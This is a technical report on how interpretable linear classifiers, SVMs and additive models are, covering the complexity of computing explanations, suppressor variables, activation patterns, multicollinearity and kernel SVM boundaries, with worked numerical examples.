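Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of model. The first is the single-layer perceptron, a linear classifier with the same form as a trained linear SVM. The second is the decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions that never repeats a question along any path. Decision trees are a special case. The third is the multilayer perceptron, a standard neural network. The table gives their results, including those for the simpler task of checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

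| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Theorists consider a problem manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time.

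For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but it may have to search a huge number of candidates to find one. If someone proposes three changes to an input that would flip a network's decision, running the network once on the changed input shows whether they do. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. For instance, a single input that fits a proposed sufficient reason but gets the other decision shows that the reason isn't sufficient. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

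Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a candidate requires another search. To find a network's smallest sufficient reason, a computer may have to try many sets of features and, for each set, search all the ways of filling in the other features for a counterexample. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which theorists believe are harder again. The differences between the classes depend on standard assumptions, such as that P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) does not equal NP.

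By this measure, linear classifiers are easier to explain than multilayer networks, except for counting completions. Decision diagrams and linear classifiers are each easier to explain than the other in one comparison, so the results don't support a single ranking of simple models.

### A four-feature example

A linear classifier might accept an input if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is at least 6. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 9, which is 3 above the threshold, so this classifier accepts it.

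A person can find the fewest changes that flip the decision by ranking the features by how much switching each one would lower the score. Switching x₁, x₂ and x₃ would lower it by 5, 3 and 1 respectively, while switching x₄ from 0 to 1 would raise it by 1. The score has to fall by more than 3, so switching x₁ alone is enough, lowering it to 4. If it weren't enough, the person would also switch the next feature in the ranking, and so on. No other set of the same size could lower the score further, so there is no need to try other combinations.

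The same sorted list gives the smallest sufficient reason. To find it, one assumes that every feature outside the reason takes its worst value, which is 0 because all the weights are positive. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees a score of only 5, but fixing x₂ = 1 as well guarantees 8, which is enough whatever x₃ and x₄ are.

The pair x₁ and x₃ is also sufficient because it guarantees exactly 6, so an input can have more than one smallest reason. Both reasons contain x₁, which follows from a result that Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*: a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing that feature alone can flip the decision.

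Sorting the weights doesn't help a person count how many of the 16 possible inputs the classifier accepts. It accepts none with x₁ = 0, because the other weights add up to only 5. It accepts all eight with x₁ = 1 except (1, 0, 0, 0), which makes 7. A person can check every case with four features, but 50 features give about a quadrillion possible inputs. The sorted list shows which features matter most, but not how many combinations of features with smaller weights reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting the accepted inputs is as hard as counting the sets of objects that fit in a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

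### How hard counting is in practice

When the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can avoid listing every input by going through the features one at a time and tallying how many combinations reach each total. In the example, two inputs score 6, one scores 7, one scores 8, two score 9 and one scores 10, which again makes 7 inputs. With 50 features and whole-number weights from 1 to 10, the tally has at most 501 entries.

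A trained SVM's weights usually have many decimal places, so nearly every combination can have its own total, and the tally may become as long as the list of inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, suggest rounding the weights to make such calculations feasible. The answer is exact only for the rounded model, which may classify some inputs differently than the original. Barceló and colleagues show that counting remains #P-complete for multilayer networks even when the weights are small whole numbers.

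Approximate counting is much easier than the table suggests. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a standard bound on random sampling that holds for any yes/no function, including a neural network. By this bound, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of inputs a model accepts to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. When the share is tiny, an estimate that could be off by a full point is useless, and linear classifiers have an advantage. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient method can keep the error small relative to the true count for linear classifiers, but that under standard assumptions no efficient method can do this for neural networks.

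### When a reason gets too long

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) extends the sorting method from yes/no features to categories and to numbers with a known range. Almost all the computation is sorting, which a computer can do for thousands of features in a fraction of a second.

In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the listener likes each of four stations. One listener scores 2.56 points above the threshold for "young". Switching each answer to the one that least favors "young" would lower the score by 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 points, or 14.82 in total. A sufficient reason is therefore a set of answers that, if kept fixed, prevents more than 14.82 − 2.56 = 12.26 points of this fall. Keeping the first two answers fixed prevents 12.33,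 so liking the first station and disliking the second is enough for the model to classify this listener as young.

The method can also give a correct answer that explains very little. Suppose the pneumonia model allows ages from 18 to 100, 10 to 40 breaths a minute, urea levels from 2 to 30 and blood pressures from 70 to 200. The high-risk patient is 70, takes 24 breaths a minute, and has a urea level of 8 and a blood pressure of 110. Changing one of these to its lowest-risk value would lower the score by 1.56 for age, 1.4 for breathing, 1.2 for urea or 1.8 for blood pressure. The patient's score is only 0.9 points above the threshold, so any one of these changes would reverse the decision. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has to include all four values, which make up the patient's complete record.

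Subercaseaux and colleagues give a more extreme case with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the model accepts scores of at least 1,250. If all the features are 1, the smallest sufficient reason contains 251 of them, because the first guarantees acceptance only together with 250 others. But if fair coin flips set the other features, the first alone leads to acceptance with a probability above 0.999999. Most people would say the model accepted the input because of the first feature.

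This suggests asking for a reason that works with high probability instead of with certainty. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that sorting and sampling can efficiently find a smallest reason of this kind for linear classifiers, if the required probability may shift slightly. They say linear classifiers are the first class of models with such a guarantee. But the proof assumes that the features outside the reason are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their argument for sorting fails when some features are more likely to be 1 than others. They also say that the method takes a lot of computation at fairly ordinary settings, even with 500 features.

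Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, relate the length of reasons to memory research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting elements before they are overloaded. In their illustration, a reason that guarantees a loan approval lists six conditions, including income, debt and length of employment. Income and debt alone might leave a 2% chance that a similar applicant gets a different decision. The shorter reason would still be more useful to many applicants.

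### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz also ask which features are enough to determine the decision for every possible input, rather than for one. Linear classifiers lose their advantage over networks on this question, because finding the smallest such set is coNP-complete for both. Finding the smallest reason for one decision takes polynomial time for a linear classifier, but for a network it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is harder than coNP-complete. For a decision diagram, finding the smallest set for every input takes polynomial time.

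A weight has the same effect on the score everywhere, but whether a feature can change the decision also depends on the other weights and the threshold. If the threshold in the four-feature example is raised from 6 to 8, the classifier accepts an input only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, because the other two features can't make up for losing either. The weights on x₃ and x₄ are still 1, but these features never affect any decision. A person reading the weights could easily miss this. To detect it in general, a computer has to find out whether some combination of the other weights comes close enough to the threshold for the feature to change the decision.

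Trees and networks are easier to explain globally than locally for a different reason. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons (sufficient sets of features from which none can be removed), and finding the smallest may require searching through them. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that the whole model has only one minimal set, so a computer can find it by trying to remove each feature once, in any order, although each check may still be hard.

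Two later results weaken the contrast between linear classifiers and networks. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that irrelevant continuous features are easy to spot in additive models with smooth curves. For a linear classifier, this means looking for weights of zero. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) consider sets of features that preserve a model's decisions with a chosen probability, averaged over a fixed data set. A computer can find a minimal set of this kind in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, although finding one for a single decision is NP-hard for networks. An auditor who wants to know which features a model generally relies on may therefore gain less from a linear classifier than an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected.

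### Adding up separate contributions

The sorting method requires only that the model add up a separate contribution from each feature and compare the total with one threshold, so the boundary doesn't have to be flat. A generalized additive model, which has one curve per feature, also meets this requirement. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that if each feature has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all, find each feature's highest and lowest contribution, and then sort as before. This works even if a neural network computes each curve.

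Interactions between features can remove this advantage. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive models whose parts are neural networks. If each network handles one feature, the number of calls to a network-checking program needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of features. If the networks can handle even small groups of features, finding that reason is as hard in the worst case as it is for an ordinary neural network. It can become manageable again when few features interact.

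Combining linear classifiers also makes explanations hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that with only two linear classifiers voting together, finding the fewest changes becomes NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete. One classifier can require a sum of at least 100 and the other a sum of at most 100, so an input that satisfies both must sum to exactly 100. Deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem. With a fixed number of decision trees, both tasks still take polynomial time.

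A question can also be harder to answer about the decision than about the score. Shapley values divide a model's output among its features by averaging what each feature adds as the others become known in different orders. For the score of a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is simply its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the average patient takes 18 breaths a minute, the patient with 24 gets 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points from breathing. But Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that computing Shapley values for the accept-or-reject decision is #P-complete, even for additive models with simple curves.

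### Hard for a computer and hard for a person

Barceló and colleagues measure how the work grows in the worst case as models get larger, and they don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. A worst-case measure can be misleading about a particular model. For example, a small network with 20 yes/no features has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them in seconds and answer every question in the table exactly. The network with two hidden units from earlier in the report also belongs to the hard class, although a person can follow it on paper.

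The measure can also make linear classifiers look easier to understand than they are. A computer can sort 50,000 weights almost instantly, but a person would need many hours just to read them. If a sufficient reason contains 300 words from an email, finding it quickly does little to help a person understand it. The theorems are good evidence that software can explain the individual decisions of linear classifiers more easily than those of large networks, but they are weak evidence that people understand linear classifiers better.

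Barceló and colleagues also found that identifying the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, under a further assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights. This supports the idea that deeper networks are harder to explain, though it too is a worst-case result.

### Units change the weights

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. In the pneumonia model, age has a weight of 0.03 per year, which becomes 0.0025 if the hospital records age in months. The model makes the same decisions, but age now looks less important to someone comparing the weights.

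For a linear SVM, changing the units before training can also change the decisions. The SVM looks for the widest band, and stretching one feature changes which band is widest. Suppose someone records q in units ten times smaller, so that the two training points become (2, 20) and (0, 0). After training and conversion back to the original units, the classifier is roughly:

f(x) = 0.01p + 0.99q − 1

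The original SVM gave p and q equal weights of 0.5. In the new one, p has almost no effect on the score, although the data contain the same information. The score of the point (3, 0.5) falls from 0.75 to about −0.48, so its classification changes from positive to negative. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights doesn't have this problem. Its weights adjust to the new units, so its predictions stay the same.

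Carmichael and Marron note that analysts commonly rescale the data before training, for example by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies). This makes the weights easier to compare, but each weight then gives the effect of one standard deviation instead of one year or one breath. To convert the weight for age back into an effect per year, a reader needs the standard deviation of age in the training data. Training on data from a hospital with a wider range of ages would change the conversion, and possibly the boundary.

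### A score is not a probability

An SVM's score can be any positive or negative number, on a scale that the training problem sets, so the pneumonia patient's score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being high-risk.

The score can also change without changing any decisions. With a large C, the two-point SVM has weights of 0.5 and a constant of −1. With C = 0.1 and the constant set to −0.4, its weights are 0.2. Both versions have the boundary p + q = 2, so they classify every input the same way. But the point (1, 2) scores 0.5 in the first version and 0.2 in the second, and someone who took the score as a measure of confidence would think the second classification was much less certain.

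Dividing the score by ‖w‖ removes this difference, since the point is 0.71 from the boundary in both versions. The distance still doesn't show how often inputs that far from the boundary are positive, so it isn't a probability. Analysts who need probabilities usually fit a second formula to the SVM's scores on examples held back from training. To understand the final output, a person then has to understand that formula as well as the weights.

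## Why the weights of a linear model can mislead

The weights of a linear classifier show how each input affects its score, such as how much one extra breath per minute changes it. People often want to use the weights to learn about the world as well. A doctor who sees a large weight on age may conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. A neuroscientist who sees a large weight on one electrode may conclude that the brain activity under study takes place near it. These conclusions can be wrong even when the model is as accurate as possible and the reader fully understands the formula.

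*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the features that influence a model's output from those that are statistically related to the target, which is whatever the model is supposed to predict. In a linear model, the features that influence the output are those with non-zero weights. Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the blood. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model can then diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. Sex gets a non-zero weight even though it is statistically unrelated to the disease, so a clinician who takes it for a risk factor is mistaken.

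### A feature that only cancels noise

Statisticians call sex in this example a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target, but it helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example from brain recording. One electrode picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1.

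A linear SVM does the same thing with only four training examples. The signal is 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and the heartbeat can be 1 or −1 in either class. The first feature, p, is the signal plus the heartbeat, and the second, q, is the heartbeat alone.

| Class | Signal | Heartbeat | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
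| Negative | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The feature q alone can't predict the class, because each class has one example with q = 1 and one with q = −1. The feature p alone can't separate the two middle examples. The linear SVM with the widest band is f = p − q. The two middle examples differ only in q, by 2, and their scores must differ by at least 2, so the weight on q must be −1 or lower. The other two examples then require a weight of at least 1 on p. The two weights are equally large, although only p helps predict the class on its own.

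The formula is still an exact description of the model. Raising q by 1 lowers the score by 1 for every input, and everything in the previous section about distances and sufficient reasons still holds. But the weight doesn't show that the second electrode picks up brain activity. According to Haufe and colleagues, a reader can infer from the two non-zero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the features. They imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut using classifier weights and could therefore remove healthy tissue and miss the tissue that matters.

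The features can also be brain activity at different times. A classifier that detects whether a person has just seen a picture may put a large weight on brain activity from before the picture appeared, because this gives it a baseline to subtract.

### A useless feature with twice the weight

A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In the main example from Haufe and colleagues, the average of (p, q) is (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other. Both classes have the same bell-shaped noise, with this covariance matrix:

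Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The noise has a variance of 1.02 in p and 0.15 in q. The −0.30 means p tends to be low when q is high. Since q has the same distribution in both classes, it contains no information about the class.

For data like these, linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible classifier. It calculates the weights by multiplying the inverse of Σ by the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0). The weights are (7.14, 14.29), so the useless feature gets twice the weight of the useful one.

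The weight on q is 2 because when q is one unit above its average, the noise in p is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units below its average. Adding 2q to p therefore cancels the part of the noise that is predictable from q. This lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 − 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42, while the class averages stay 3 apart. The correlation between the output and the class rises from 0.83 to 0.92, and the error rate falls from about 7% to 1%. In the same sample, q alone had a correlation of only 0.04 with the class.

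A linear SVM trained on a large sample of these data would learn nearly the same ratio of weights, because among all weightings that keep the class averages equally far apart, this ratio leaves the least noise and therefore the smallest total shortfall from the edges of the band.

The features' units explain part of the effect. Over the whole data set, p has a standard deviation of 1.81 and q has a standard deviation of 0.39. If an analyst rescales both features to have the same standard deviation, the weights become 1.81 for p and 0.77 for q, so q's weight is no longer the larger. But q's weight is still over 40% of p's, so a reader would still take q to be informative.

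### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from the weights to what the neuroscientist wanted to know. The weights are a recipe for extracting the signal from the features. To find out which features contain the signal, one has to turn the problem around and predict each feature from the model's output. The answer is the activation pattern:

a = Σₓw / Var(f)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over the whole data set, with both classes together, and Var(f) is the variance of the model's score. Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one feature and the score.

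In the example, combining the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of p, which makes it 3.27, and changes nothing else. With weights of 1 and 2:

Σₓw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only p carries the signal. The four-example SVM gives the same result. The variances there are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so weights of 1 and −1 give (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

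Weights are proportional to activation patterns when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but real measurements rarely meet this condition. Haufe and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating an 8-by-8 grid of sensors with a weak signal in two corners and a much stronger distractor that overlapped the signal in one of those corners. They trained logistic regression on 100 such data sets. The correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for the plain weights, 0.65 with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. For the activation patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. The weights were also large in a corner that contained no signal, consistently enough that they would have passed a test of statistical significance.

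However, Haufe and colleagues prove that for linear discriminant analysis and other models that minimize squared error, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the target, which can be calculated from the data without training a model. In the simulation, this covariance did about as well as the activation patterns. So for these models, the pattern describes the data and leaves out everything specific to the model. The equivalence isn't exact for an SVM, which minimizes a different objective.

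An engineer who maintains the model still needs the weights. If the heartbeat electrode fails and always reads 0, the four-example SVM becomes f = p and can no longer separate the two middle examples. The activation pattern doesn't show this dependence on the electrode, because its entry for q is zero. The surgeon still needs the pattern, but it shows only association, so it can highlight a brain region that is merely active at the same time as the one that matters.

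### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this problem into a formal test for feature attribution methods, which score the importance of each feature. A method passes if it has the statistical association property, meaning that every feature it marks as significantly important is statistically associated with the target. Reading importance from the weights of a linear model fails the test because suppressors can have large weights. Many popular methods for explaining complex models also fail, including LIME and SHAP, which a later section describes.

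They argue from this that simple models share the faults of post-hoc explanations. The usual reading of a linear model assumes that its features are independent, and so do most attribution methods. One of their examples is a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so an accurate model may need to use age to correct for that rise. Without knowing how the features are related in the training data, one can't tell from the weight on age whether the model treats age as a risk factor or subtracts its effect from blood pressure.

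A non-zero weight on sex may remove the influence of sex from another feature, as in the blood marker example, so a fairness auditor who finds a weight on sex or race could wrongly conclude that the model discriminates by it. Weights can also mislead people about what to change. For the heartbeat SVM, reaching the nearest point where the decision flips (see the previous section) means changing both p and q, but changing q would alter the model's output but not the brain state that the model is supposed to detect.

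Checking whether a feature matters to the model's accuracy doesn't expose a suppressor either. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what several methods do on two-feature data of the same kind. One of them, permutation importance, shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model gets. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, q is clearly important by this measure, because shuffling it would raise the error rate from 1% to about 12%, which is worse than the 7% of a model without q.

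It is debatable whether the statistical association property is the right test. Suppose a class is positive exactly when two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the class, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to treat both flips as unimportant, although nothing else predicts the class. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that crediting suppressors is a problem, but similarly objects to measuring features one at a time, because features can together provide information that none of them has alone. A linear classifier can't use the coin-flip interaction, so this objection applies more strongly to kernel SVMs and neural networks.

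The suppressor q gives no information about the class on its own, but someone who already knows that p = 0 can work out the class from it. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) distinguishes marginal importance, which a feature has on its own, from conditional importance, which it has once the other features are known. A suppressor has only conditional importance. A feature with a near-duplicate in the data is the opposite case, because it predicts the target on its own but adds little once the duplicate is known.

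### Near-duplicates with opposite signs

Statisticians call strong correlation among features multicollinearity. Sharma, Liu and colleagues studied its effects on linear regression in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026). Linear regression uses the same weighted sum as a linear classifier but predicts a number. One of their data sets covers 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The model predicts this temperature from 81 features. One is the number of elements in the material. The other 80 are ten statistical summaries (the mean, the range and so on) of each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass.

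With about 16,000 training examples, the model explained 73.8% of the variation in the training data and 73.5% in new data, so it had not overfitted. But many similar features had weights of opposite signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are almost the same quantity and correlate in the same direction with the critical temperature, but one got a positive weight and the other a negative one. Taken literally, these weights would mean that heavier atoms both raise and lower the critical temperature.

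Two features are enough to show how this happens. Rescale both features and the target to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r be the correlation between the features, and let R₁ and R₂ be their correlations with the target. The weights that minimize the squared error are:

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²)

w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²)

If two features have a correlation of r = 0.99 with each other and correlations of R₁ = 0.60 and R₂ = 0.58 with the target, their standardized weights are 1.30 and −0.70. The second feature has a large negative weight despite its strong positive correlation with the target. Swapping R₁ and R₂ also swaps the weights, although the data hardly change. The sum of the two features contains nearly all their information about the target, and the model can do only slightly better by also using the small difference between them. Because this difference is so small,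 using it requires large weights of opposite signs.

The gain is tiny. Both features together explain 37% of the variation in the target, and the first alone explains 36%.

### The variance inflation factor

Multicollinearity also makes weights vary from one data set to the next. How much the weight of a feature j varies depends partly on how well linear regression can predict that feature from all the others. If the feature has a variance of 1 and the others explain a share Rⱼ² of it, the unexplained part has a variance of 1 − Rⱼ².

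In ordinary least-squares regression, the weight on feature j depends only on this unexplained part, because the other features can account for the rest. With a single feature of variance v, N examples and noise of variance σ², the estimated weight has a variance of about σ²/(Nv). Replacing v with 1 − Rⱼ² gives:

Var(wⱼ) = (σ²/N) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

The last factor is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It is 1 when the other features can't predict feature j at all, and it grows without limit as they come closer to predicting it perfectly. In the two-feature example it is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so each weight's standard deviation is about seven times what it would be with uncorrelated features.

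A VIF above 10 indicates severe multicollinearity by a common rule of thumb. In the superconductor data, one of the features based on atomic radius has a VIF of around 10,000, so its weight varies about 100 times as much as it would without multicollinearity. A reader who ranked the features by weight would put this one near the top, even though the other features can predict it almost perfectly.

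More data solves only part of the problem. When Sharma and colleagues trained the model on 500 random samples of 810 materials, many weights varied by at least their average size. With samples twenty times as large, the weights were much more stable, but those of similar features still had opposite signs. An analyst who retrained the model to check its weights would get the same contradictory signs each time and might take this as confirmation.

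A low VIF doesn't rule out a suppressor. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the correlation between p and q over the whole data set is −0.43, which gives a VIF of only 1.2. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which a weight had the opposite sign to the feature's own relationship with the outcome, at a VIF of 1.10, or a correlation of about 0.3 between the two features. When all the correlations are positive, the formula for w₂ gives a negative weight if r is greater than R₂/R₁, so a weak correlation between the features can reverse the sign of the weight on a feature that is only weakly related to the target. The VIF can't detect this because it is calculated from the features alone.

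### What ridge regularization repairs

Ridge regularization adds a penalty on the squared weights, with a strength α that the analyst chooses. The penalty shrinks large weights of opposite signs when they improve accuracy only slightly. When Sharma and colleagues set α to 0.1, the weights of the superconductor model varied much less between small samples, and most of the sign reversals disappeared. A version of the VIF adapted to ridge can't exceed 1/(4α), which is 2.5 when α is 0.1.

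The penalty doesn't show which weights are right, though. The table gives the results for the two-feature example.

| α | w₁ | w₂ | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 35% |

The three models predict almost equally well, but the second feature has a negative weight in two of them and a positive weight in the third. Analysts usually choose α by testing which value predicts best on new data, but here that gives them little reason to prefer one set of weights. Sharma and colleagues conclude that no single value of α is right for interpretation, and they suggest starting with fewer features.

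A linear SVM has the same penalty built in, since it minimizes ½‖w‖² plus C times the shortfalls. A small C has the same effect as a large α. In the heartbeat example, the weights are 1 and −1 when C is 1, and 0.4 and 0 when C is 0.1. The second pair points from one class average to the other, as Carmichael and Marron's result for small C predicts. But the suppressor now has no weight, so the SVM gives the two middle examples the same score. In this example, weights that match the signal don't produce a classifier that works.

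Other standard remedies have similar limits. Sparse models leave fewer features to investigate, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, but a suppressor that improves accuracy can still be selected. Analysts can also whiten the features, which means transforming them before training so that they are no longer correlated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests several whitening methods on two-feature suppressor data.

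This 2026 paper shows that only one of them, partial regression, removes the suppressor's influence from the best classifier. After the others, the suppressor can keep a non-zero weight.

### Additive models

Generalized additive models replace each weight with a curve, and people often recommend them as a more flexible transparent model. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain that these curves can be ambiguous too, because the data only constrain their sum. If a model adds a curve for age to a curve for blood pressure, raising the age curve by 5 everywhere and lowering the blood pressure curve by 5 everywhere leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts can rule out such shifts by requiring each curve to average zero.

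Correlated features cause a harder version of the problem. If a curve in one feature can approximate a curve in another, models can divide the effect between the two features differently and still make nearly the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data in which the target depends directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆. Another feature, X₃, affects the target only through other features, and X₅ is roughly the square of X₃. They trained additive models, with a small neural network for each curve, first on the correct three features and then with X₃ in place of X₅. The typical error was 0.528 for the first set and 0.539 for the second, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would have a clear, accurate chart of how X₃ affects its predictions, but no sign that X₅ was involved.

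Penalizing correlation between the curves doesn't fully solve this, because uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several models that predict about equally well and letting them choose using their knowledge of the subject. This loses part of the appeal of a simple model, which was having one formula to read.

In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) find that additive models, like linear ones, can give false importance to suppressors. As a remedy, they extend activation patterns to additive models.

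### How often the weights mislead

These examples show that weights can mislead, but not how often. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with a weak signal and a lot of noise. They took real recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, divided the recordings into two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. The noise was therefore realistic, and they knew which electrodes carried the signal. They varied the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes that carried it, trained a linear SVM each time, and ranked the electrodes by the average size of their weights.

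Electrodes without a signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and in most cases they were unlikely to reach the top ten. The standard method, which tests each electrode separately, also produced false detections, but when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that people can sometimes trust the weights to show where the signal is.

This is good evidence that the worst cases aren't typical, at least for recordings like these. But it comes from one patient, and the researchers didn't add a strong distractor like the one in the earlier simulation. They also say it's hard to know whether a real problem has a strong enough signal, and a reader of the weights would need to know this.

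The choice of model may have helped too. In the two-feature example, making the signal stronger would leave the weights of linear discriminant analysis in the ratio 1 to 2. But when the classes are far apart, a linear SVM can separate them with small weights, and cancelling noise improves the separation little, so its weights point more nearly from one class average to the other.

### Neural networks have the same problem

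None of this favours neural networks. A network that predicts as well as possible also has to use suppressors, and its flexibility gives it more ways to divide an effect among correlated features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor, d. The model sees three features:

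x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best rule is to check whether (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) is positive. Any model that matches this rule has to use x₃, even though x₃ is pure distractor. LIME, a version of SHAP, and a gradient-based method all gave x₃ substantial importance.

To correct this, PatternLocal approximates the complex model with a linear one near the input of interest, then converts the linear weights into an activation pattern using similar examples from the training data. In this example it gave x₃ almost no importance, and it did better than the other methods on test images with known answers. It is more delicate than the original method for linear models because it needs enough similar examples and its result depends on how well the linear approximation matches the complex model.

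A linear SVM still has a practical advantage, because its weights are exact and converting them into a pattern takes one matrix multiplication. But the conversion requires the covariance of the features, which isn't part of the model. Without the training data or similar data, someone who has the SVM's formula can work out every decision it will make but may not know which features are related to what it predicts.

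## Support vector machines with curved boundaries

A linear SVM gives each feature a weight that has the same effect on the score everywhere, though these weights can mislead. A kernel SVM usually has no such weights for its original features. It has support vectors, alphas, a constant and a kernel, so its interpretability depends on how much a person can learn from those.

### Three points on a line

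Suppose there is one feature, x, and three training examples. The examples at 0 and 4 are negative and the one at 2 is positive, as if x were a hormone that is healthy only at middling levels. A linear classifier with one feature has a single threshold, so it can't separate these classes. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can:

k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²)

This similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 for inputs that are 1 apart and 0.02 for inputs that are 2 apart. With a large C, training gives alphas of 0.683, 1.367 and 0.683 and a constant of −0.342:

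f(x) = 1.367 exp(−(x − 2)²) − 0.683 exp(−x²) − 0.683 exp(−(x − 4)²) − 0.342

The slope in the table is the rate at which the score changes as x rises. In a linear SVM, this slope would be the weight on x.

| x | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| −1 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.09 | −1.51 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 14 | −0.34 | 0.00 |

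The SVM classifies values of x between 1.06 and 2.94 as positive. Raising x from 0 to 4 first raises the score and then lowers it, so no single weight can describe the effect of x. The score's slope is zero at x = 2, even though x is the model's only input.

Far from the data, all three similarities are practically zero, so the constant determines the class. This SVM classifies x = 1,000 as negative, although no training example is near that value. If the three labels were reversed, the constant would be +0.342 and the same input would be positive. The score also no longer measures distance from the boundary. The input 1,000 scores −0.34 and the input 0 scores −1, but 0 is much closer to the boundary.

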